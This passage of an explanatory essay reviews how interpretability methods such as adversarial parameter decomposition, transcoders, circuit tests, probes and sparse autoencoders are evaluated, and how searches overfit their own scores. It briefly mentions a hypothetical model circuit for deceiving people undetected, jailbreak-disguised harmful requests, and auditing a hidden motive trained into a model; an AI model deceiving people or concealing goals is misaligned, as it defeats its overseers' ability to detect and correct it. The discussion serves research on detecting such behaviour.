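where g is its importance and r is any number from 0 to 1. An important part (g = 1) always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength, and one with an importance of 0.6 can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

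This demand also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains how the model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, the two sets together should still do both tasks. In the lookup table, the explanations of any two inputs interfere.

In practice, the demand seems to prevent the splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

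### From attributions to an adversary

Nobody can test every selection of thousands of parts, so each version of the method approximates this requirement differently. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output, then kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked parts and trained them to reproduce the output. Researchers had to choose that number in advance, and gradient estimates can be poor, as they were for circuits. Each part was also as large as the whole network, so the method required a great deal of computation.

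*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one parts and redefined a part's importance as how much it resists ablation. Training draws r at random for every part, so each combination has some chance of coming up over many steps, and penalizes any change in the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but at language-model scale it had faults that random draws had not revealed.

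Random draws tend to miss the worst combinations. Suppose 100 parts judged unimportant each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel. Setting each part's strength at random typically moves the total by about 0.3, which is easy to overlook. But keeping the 50 parts that raise the logit and removing the 50 that lower it moves the total by 5.

The 2026 version adds an adversary, an optimizer that looks for such combinations. It adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the output as different from the model's as possible, while the decomposition trains to keep the output the same. The objective still includes random draws, mainly because training could otherwise stall early.

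An unrestricted adversary would be too strict. A network in superposition has many mechanisms that are idle on a given input but still add a little noise. If the 100 small effects above are noise of this kind, they cancel in ordinary use, and the parts that produce them should count as unimportant. But an unrestricted adversary could choose ablations that make these effects add up and change the output, so nearly every part would count as important.

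Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choice for many inputs. In their evaluations, it must choose one value of r per part for a whole batch of text. During training, it carries its choices over from one batch to the next and makes only three adjustments per step. Noise has different signs on different inputs, so a selection that moves the logit by 5 on one prompt would typically move it by less than 1 on another. A systematic fault affects many prompts in the same way, so the restricted adversary can still find it.

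### Results for a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It has 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. About 10,000 parts of the decomposition were in use, and on average 205 of them were important at each token. The table gives the loss on new text and how far through its training the original model had reached the same loss.

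| Parts included | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column exaggerates small differences because a model's loss falls very slowly late in training. An increase of 0.01 corresponds to 18% less compute. Even so, a perfect decomposition would have the same loss in every row that keeps all of its important parts. Removing the parts rated as having no importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do something useful.

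OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 recovered about 10% while replacing only one layer, whereas the parts here replace nearly the whole model and recover 8% to 27%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and training.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily make reconstruction from the important parts alone almost perfect by adding it to the training objective. They chose not to because this score can be gamed, so they consider it informative only while nothing optimizes it directly. The score is still not an independent check, because they monitor it when tuning the method, and training can sample the ablation that removes all the unimportant parts.

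The results against a stronger adversary are much worse:

| Adversary's optimization steps | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the model predicts keep a geometric average of 44% of their original probability. With 20 steps, the altered model's text is still not entirely nonsensical. With 160 steps, the predicted tokens keep about a hundred-billionth of their probability. The decomposition therefore meets the strong demand only against a fairly weak search for exceptions.

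### Six parts or 150

The parts can also serve as components of a circuit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that predicts "her", once with an adversary and once without.

| Search | Parts found | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Others at random strengths | Others set by an adversary |
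|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two easily understood paths. One carries the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other detects the verb and promotes a pronoun. They even work for "The lady lost". Someone who saw only the first search's results might conclude that the model uses six parts and that the rest interfere.

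The same two paths are the strongest in the larger circuit, so the six parts do belong to the mechanism, but they leave out whatever keeps the model from predicting other words. A search with random strengths found 14 parts, but an adversary could again reduce the probability to below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that most circuits found by masks without an adversary have the same fault.

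They also treat the small circuits' success as a warning sign, since these circuits often do the task better than the model. But the 150 parts, run alone, outscore the model by even more. Both searches reward a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the model's 0.586, much like the task loss that Gao and colleagues used, and adding an adversary does not correct this. The 0.443 also comes from an adversary with the same four steps as the one in the search, so a stronger adversary might lower it further.

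### Transcoders in unfamiliar conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders they had trained to preserve the same model's final output. When transcoders replace all four MLPs at once, each can receive either the clean signal from the original model or the altered signal that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. A replacement that computes what the MLP computes should do about equally well in both cases.

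| Replacement for the MLPs | Increase in loss with clean inputs | Increase in loss with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained on altered inputs had evidently learned to correct one another's errors. If the first always outputs 0.9 where the MLP would output 1, the second can learn to multiply by 1.11, which makes it overshoot when it receives the correct value. The final output is right during training, but neither transcoder does what its MLP does. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

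The best transcoders beat the decomposition in the conditions they were trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as an expected drawback of faithfulness. That is plausible, but the test is somewhat easier for their method. They explain that the decomposition's training already covers many partial ablations, including some that resemble both conditions, while each transcoder trained in only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison. Ordinary transcoders also have less chance to correct one another, because each learns to match its own MLP's output separately.

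### Editing the weights by hand

A better check is to use the parts for something training never rewarded. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They found a part in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon but hardly ever on the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that strongly promotes the token "o".

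The edit worked, with limited effects on other text. For comparison, small weight updates known as LoRA adapters were trained to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed general text more. One trained on 947 examples was better on both measures.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts just for emoticons. The edit's success also shows only that the part detects emoticons. It doesn't show what the part originally wrote, because the new direction came from elsewhere.

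Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested a decomposition by using it to edit a model. They decomposed only the mechanisms that a 12-layer model uses to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They then chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even in ordinary code. Its predictions hardly changed on most other text, including places where the original model predicted "np" for a different reason.

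Vigouroux and Sharkey call this a stricter test of mechanistic faithfulness because the decomposition doesn't explicitly optimize for it. They tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick a success out of many attempts. But they accept that short memorized phrases are an easy case, and editing more general knowledge may be much harder.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report a less favourable result in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They propose a rival method that trains parts to reconstruct a matrix's output directly and ties each part to a feature in the activations. They applied both methods to one matrix in each of three models. In one test, a language model had to pick out the odd one among five text examples, four of which activated the same part. In the other, they deleted the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature and measured how specifically that feature changed, compared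 with deleting random parts.

| Model | Odd one out, adversarial method (chance is 0.20) | Odd one out, rival method | Editing, adversarial method (random is 1) | Editing, rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarially trained parts were no easier to understand than chance, and edits with them were no more specific than random ones. This is a serious problem if it holds generally, but the comparison has weaknesses. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say the minimality weight is one of the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning. Changing a single matrix in a deep model may also barely affect the final output, which would give the method little to learn from. The editing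 test used features from a sparse autoencoder, which may favour a method that builds on activations.

Cao and colleagues also added and removed the ablation objectives and found mixed effects on their scores. Robustness to ablation therefore doesn't automatically produce parts that people can understand or use.

### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because idle mechanisms produce noise, but they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which inputs. For example, a researcher who removes a model's knowledge of biology would choose parts that matter for biology. That choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated prompt, and if it did, the model's output would get worse only on that prompt.

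This standard is sensible for editing but less suitable for ruling out a rare mechanism, because the exceptions may be what matters. It also lets researchers make the kind of choice that Miller and colleagues found in circuit tests. The same decomposition looks fairly robust after 20 steps and useless after 160, so a researcher who chooses the number of steps after seeing the results can support either conclusion. Bushnaq and colleagues report the whole range and expect that much higher robustness is possible with better training.

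### What the adversary cannot reach

Some false explanations would still get a perfect score, even against a very strong adversary. The adversary can only weaken parts that are marked as unimportant in the decomposition, and only on the training text. The search can still exploit anything these changes do not affect, so a stronger objective partly moves the Goodhart problem to properties the adversary cannot test.

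Redundant mechanisms are the clearest example. Suppose parts A and B each raise the right answer's logit 10 above the alternative's. With both, the answer's probability is almost exactly 1, and with A alone it is still 0.99995. Calling only A important scores better on minimality. The adversary can then remove B, restore it or set it to half strength, and the output will barely change. The explanation therefore passes every test the adversary can run, even though it omits one of the two parts that produce the answer. If someone deleted A to erase the answer, the model would still give it because of B.

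Exposing the omission requires removing an important part, which the adversary is not allowed to do. Wang and colleagues' completeness test removed such parts from GPT-2's names circuit. Vigouroux and Sharkey used a similar test on individual parts. If removing a part damages the circuit much more than the full model, the model probably has a substitute that the circuit lacks. They first trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. The decomposition missed many of the duplicated parts. They found no sign of missing parts in the "numpy" circuit, but found preliminary evidence of them in a decomposition for CSS, a language for styling web pages.

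The adversary also can't reveal errors in directions that are absent from the training data. Suppose a row of the matrix is (3, 7), and every training input lies along the first axis. The decomposition could split the row into (3, 100) and (0, −93). The second part outputs zero on every training input, so removing it there has no effect. On the input (0, 1), removing it changes the output from 7 to 100.

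Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this when they ran an ordinary decomposition on the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts alone. It reconstructed the model's answers correctly, but removing any of its parts heavily disrupted the model's output on other text. They fixed this by including general text in the training, though the training still doesn't check inputs that are unusual even for general text.

Different runs also produce parts that don't match closely. The average similarity between the closest matches, measured on the directions that parts write, was 0.48, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts and 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Some of this difference may come from drift, in which two matrices change their shared directions together and still work as a pair. The adversary should prevent drift by mixing original and altered weights, but Vigouroux and Sharkey still see signs of it in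 attention. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that runs may also differ because a network has many equally faithful decompositions.

The measure of simplicity is a further weak point. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some parts did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether v · x was strongly positive or strongly negative. Minimality gave no reason to separate the jobs, because one part that is important at 512 tokens costs the same as two that are important at 256 each. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to use:

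penalty = uses × log₂(1 + uses)

The penalty is now about 4,610 for the single part and about 4,100 for the pair, so splitting lowers it. But this penalty is another proxy, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is. Training against adversarial ablations doesn't help here, because a part that does two jobs can be perfectly robust to the removal of all the others.

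An Alignment Forum reader of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a related concern about minimality. If the method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, it might do badly on mechanisms that are useful on many tokens, which the reader guesses are the most important ones to interpret. For example, a circuit for deceiving people without getting caught might be fairly rare in pretraining but much more active after later training. The decomposition does contain parts that are important at almost every token, including two in the second layer's attention (97% and nearly 100% of tokens) that help heads attend to recent tokens. But attending to recent tokens is much simpler than deception, so this is only weak evidence that the method could find such a circuit.

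## Tests that played no part in the search

An adversary can expose only the faults that its objective covers. To find other faults, researchers need a test whose result did not influence their choice of explanation. Many studies just compute the same score on new examples, which removes only part of the problem.

### New data and a new criterion

In the earlier arithmetic of picking a winner, each candidate's score was its true quality plus an error. That error has two sources:

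score = quality + luck with the examples + error built into the score

Suppose the three terms (true quality, built-in error and luck) are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 5.6 on average, and each term contributes a third of that, or 1.9. On new examples the winner has only average luck, so its expected score falls to 3.7. This drop corrects only part of the overfitting. The new score is still twice the true quality, because the built-in error carries over to every new example. Under a second criterion with an unrelated error, the winner would score 1.9 on average. Real criteria usually share some of their errors, so the result would lie between 1.9 and 3.7.

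*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates a built-in error with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. With B ablated to zero, a circuit containing only A gives the right output for both inputs. There are no other inputs, so new data could not reveal the error. But if the input is 0 and someone sets B to 1, the network outputs 1 and the A-only circuit predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such change. A preference for small circuits makes the problem worse because it rules out this correct circuit.

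Here it is obvious which intervention to try. In a large network, finding the intervention that separates two explanations is itself an unsolved problem.

### Null tests

A null test applies a method where there is nothing for it to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced one for probes. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorizing words. They then computed

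selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer was right on 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The first probe could have got most of its score by memorizing, though the two were about equally accurate on the real tags. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently than accuracy did. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

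Random labels are an imperfect baseline. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on random tags. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested it was the best. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation contains no information about the random task. If an activation identifies its word, a probe can use it to look up that word's tag.

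A control is most informative when it imitates a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would let it recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

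Drori's nonsense task and the dictionaries with frozen random parts are null tests too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general version and takes its name from a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions with the standard analysis of the time. The equivalent for a neural network is to run the whole method on copies with random weights, then compute

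p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 4 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 5 ÷ 101, or just under 0.05. If none match, 20 copies are enough to bring p below 0.05.

The paper compared probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, a 2018 Google model, with probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model were far more accurate than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only on the middle layers. Individual words already contain much of the information a probe needs, and random layers pass it on. The real model may well represent sentiment, but this kind of probe accuracy doesn't show that it learned to do so in training.

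Other findings pass the test. A probe using only the word embeddings of a small Pythia model explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places. Adding random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the versions with random layers.

A null test shows how high the score can go when there is nothing to explain, but it uses the same score, so a wrong explanation can still pass. The circuit with only component A, for example, is wrong but would easily beat circuits from random networks. Researchers must also choose the null. They can randomize all the weights, randomize one block, rotate the activations or use a half-trained model, and each choice rules out a different explanation of a high score.

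### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr, so their mechanism was known. The other four were the names, Greater-Than and documentation circuits, and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences (it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"). Both compiled circuits passed three strict tests, but the others mostly failed.

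| Test | Requirement | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model about as often as the model outscores the circuit | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model has a score unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Every connection matters more than connections added at random | Induction, documentation |

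The names and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The first two tests treat the circuit as good unless the data show otherwise, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

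The minimality test has a different gap, because it removes one connection at a time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The output is 1 when an odd number of components are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = 1 if the inputs differ, v₆ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is exactly right, and removing any one component breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together does not, because they only cancel each other.

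Shi and colleagues also ran two less strict tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the names and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit fails if it lacks even one essential connection. If a task needs 20 particular connections, a random 90% of the model contains all of them only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Outperforming random circuits therefore shows that a circuit contains important connections, but it is only weak evidence that the circuit contains the right mechanism.

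In the test of necessity, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing equally many random connections from outside it. The documentation circuit no longer passed when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model. With resampling, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the names circuit or only the Greater-Than circuit, possibly because a mixture of signals from two prompts is more disruptive than a consistent set from the wrong prompt. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

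Li and Subramani later found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs are not specific to their tasks, which points to a further problem with necessity tests that compare a circuit with random connections. A circuit can pass such a test because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything.

### Practical tasks

Another way to change the criterion is to use an explanation for a task that people already want done. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues chose text classification in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations. If a dictionary's latents match the model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few latents should need less data and tolerate more noise than one that uses raw activations.

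In one experiment, a hypothetical practitioner first chooses among five standard methods, then among those five plus classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the best score on validation data and reports its score on separate test data. This is meant to prevent a method from winning just because someone tried many versions and kept the one with the best test score.

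With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding autoencoders to the available methods brought no meaningful gain. In direct comparisons, autoencoders did no better than logistic regression on noisy labels, and did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. The researchers chose which autoencoders to use partly by average test score, which favours the autoencoders, but they worked at the layer where the standard methods did best, which favours those methods.

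The results depended heavily on the baseline. Autoencoders beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. In a follow-up on 60 datasets, autoencoders that combined information from all the tokens won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the standard methods a good way to combine tokens too. The researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times before finding a stronger baseline.

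The experiments also exposed an error that reconstruction scores would not reveal. One latent, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all. A comparison of eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 found no significant improvement in classification from newer designs, although the same post notes that they reconstruct better at a given sparsity.

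Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction lost 0.002 on familiar data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the reconstruction had dropped information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

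Because of these results, Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, and they advise others to focus much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They still found autoencoders useful for debugging. Through a latent for question marks, they discovered that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this flaw before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

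Performance on a practical task does not settle whether an explanation is true. Even a perfect dictionary could do badly at detecting "harmful intent", which may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. A false explanation can also be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from AI-written text with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Auditing tasks, such as finding the hidden motive that researchers had trained into Claude Haiku 3.5, are closer to the purpose of an explanation because they have a known answer about the model itself.

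### Proofs

A proof can eliminate the influence of luck. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest number in a list. Running a model on every input would prove its exact accuracy without any explanation. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million.

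An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that a head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can check which number in each pair gets more attention and whether the head copies each number correctly. This takes a few thousand checks instead of millions of runs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of this method, in which a verifier program takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

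A false explanation cannot inflate this bound. If the head does not attend to the largest number, the checks fail and the program certifies a low accuracy, perhaps zero. Every bound is true of the model, no matter how long the researcher searches for an explanation that gives a higher one. But running the model on every input gives the best possible bound without requiring an explanation, so a bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short.

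Proofs are difficult because explanations leave out small effects, and a proof has to assume the worst about them. Suppose ten unexplained terms can each change a logit by up to 0.1 in either direction. They may mostly cancel in practice, but the proof must allow for a total of 1.0. If the right answer leads by only 0.8, the proof cannot certify it. *Compact Proofs* identifies such compounding errors as a key obstacle and covers only one-layer models without MLPs. Its proofs also produced no substantially new insights into the models.

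Hadad and colleagues prove a property closer to faithfulness, namely that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every image in a small neighbourhood around a given one. To prove this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input and run verification software on it. Their search removes a component only if the software can still prove the property. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the distance only on sampled images.

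| Image dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

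All of the proved circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood, but the search enforced this condition, so it is not an independent check. For this objective, the measured value and the true value are the same. The sampled searches took less than a second, and the verification software cannot yet handle large modern models.

A proof also cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same output. In the six-component network, {v₁} equals the full model on every input, and so does {v₂, v₄}. The first circuit reads x₂ directly, whereas the second computes x₁ and whether the inputs differ, then combines the two. Both still match the full model exactly when the ablated components take their values from any other input, because those values always cancel. Even the strongest possible proof about either circuit's behaviour would therefore not show which one the network relies on, or that it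 contains both.

### The three checks in MechRL

The *MechRL* study shows how researchers combine such checks when they expect a search to exploit its objective. Its agent starts with the 3,000 connections in GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest for a task and removes some at each step. It earns a reward for making the circuit smaller and pays a large penalty if faithfulness drops below a target, where

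faithfulness = 1 − (KL divergence of the circuit) ÷ (KL divergence with every connection cut)

After training on 12 tasks, the agent found circuits for 7 new ones without further training. The study then applied three checks.

| Check | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Recovery: heads and MLPs named by earlier researchers that the circuit contains | 42 of 44, over six tasks |
| Necessity: faithfulness of the model without the circuit | −0.05 to 0.04 |
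| Specificity: faithfulness of a random circuit of the same size | 0.00 |

Recovery is the most independent of the three tests, since people identified those components without using the agent's reward. But the circuits are large. The one for choosing a pronoun by gender has 628 connections and contains all seven named components. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, and each connection joins two of them, so an even spread would give every component about eight connections. A random circuit of that size would also contain nearly all the named components, without being faithful. Counting recovered connections instead of components would make the test much harder to pass by chance.

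Necessity and specificity reuse the faithfulness score from the reward, and the random baseline is very weak. If a task needs only five particular connections, a random choice of 628 from the 3,000 candidates includes all five about 0.04% of the time, and a random choice from the whole model does so even less often. Almost any circuit optimized for faithfulness, even a spurious one, would beat that baseline.

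Some spurious circuits would fail these checks. In the network with two copies of the input, B can do the same work when component A is removed, so the circuit with A alone fails the necessity check. A circuit that works by cancellation can pass this check, as component B did in the earlier example with four components. A circuit that contains the right heads but connects them wrongly could pass all three checks, as could a correct circuit with hundreds of useless connections. Useless connections are a realistic concern because the agent's circuit for the names task has 1,123 connections and a faithfulness of 0.96, while ACDC reached 0.90 with 211 connections.

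MechRL also compares the agent's circuit with a stronger baseline, a circuit of the same size made of the connections with the highest EAP-IG estimates. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks. Between 30% and 50% of its connections ranked too low to be in the baseline, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks. This is good evidence that the agent does more than copy its starting list, though it again relies on faithfulness as the measure.

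The strongest rival circuit would come from a search as thorough as the original, so researchers could reward the same agent for finding an equally small and faithful circuit that avoids the named components. If the agent found one, faithfulness at that size would not be enough to identify the mechanism. Researchers could also train the agent on a nonsense task, as Drori did with pruning, and see whether the resulting circuits pass.

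### How a check wears out

Any of these checks can become part of the search if a researcher revises the method after each failure. Suppose a false explanation has a 5% chance of passing a check. If the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 passes, even if none of the revisions improved anything. The true figure is probably lower because successive versions of a method resemble each other. But researchers also revise with the last failure in mind, which makes a pass more likely.

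A quality score can become part of the objective within a single paper. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to choose settings for their probes. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a sensible way to design a probe, but it means the 16.6-point score is no longer independent evidence about the chosen probe.

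A test can also become part of the search through wide use in a field, without anyone trying to game it. Smith and colleagues point out that a practical task on which autoencoders fail can still measure later progress, and that an experiment on removing knowledge from models became one of SAEBench's scores this way. Once designers compare new autoencoders by that score, the designs that survive will tend to do well on it, whether or not they are better at what it is meant to measure.

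Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose a test after seeing the results. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for interpretability. The researcher would record the ablation, the score, the rival circuits and the threshold for passing before running the test. This would help somewhat in circuit research, where Miller and colleagues found that a test involves many choices. Preregistration suits claims that someone already wants to confirm, but it is of little use for exploring a model to form ideas. It also doesn't stop a researcher from preregistering a flawed criterion.

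A reserved test is one that a method's designers never see. Kantamneni and colleagues reserved theirs only partly. Their practitioner chose among methods using validation data, but the researchers had already used test scores to narrow down the autoencoders. The MIB leaderboard reserves sentences, but its ablation is public, so entrants can use the same one in their search. To catch errors built into the score, the organizers would have to reserve an intervention too, for example by changing internal values in ways that no entrant had trained on.

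Each use of a reserved test reveals something about it, so it needs replacing from time to time. Networks with planted mechanisms are convenient for this because their builders can train a new one for every round and already know which mechanism it contains.
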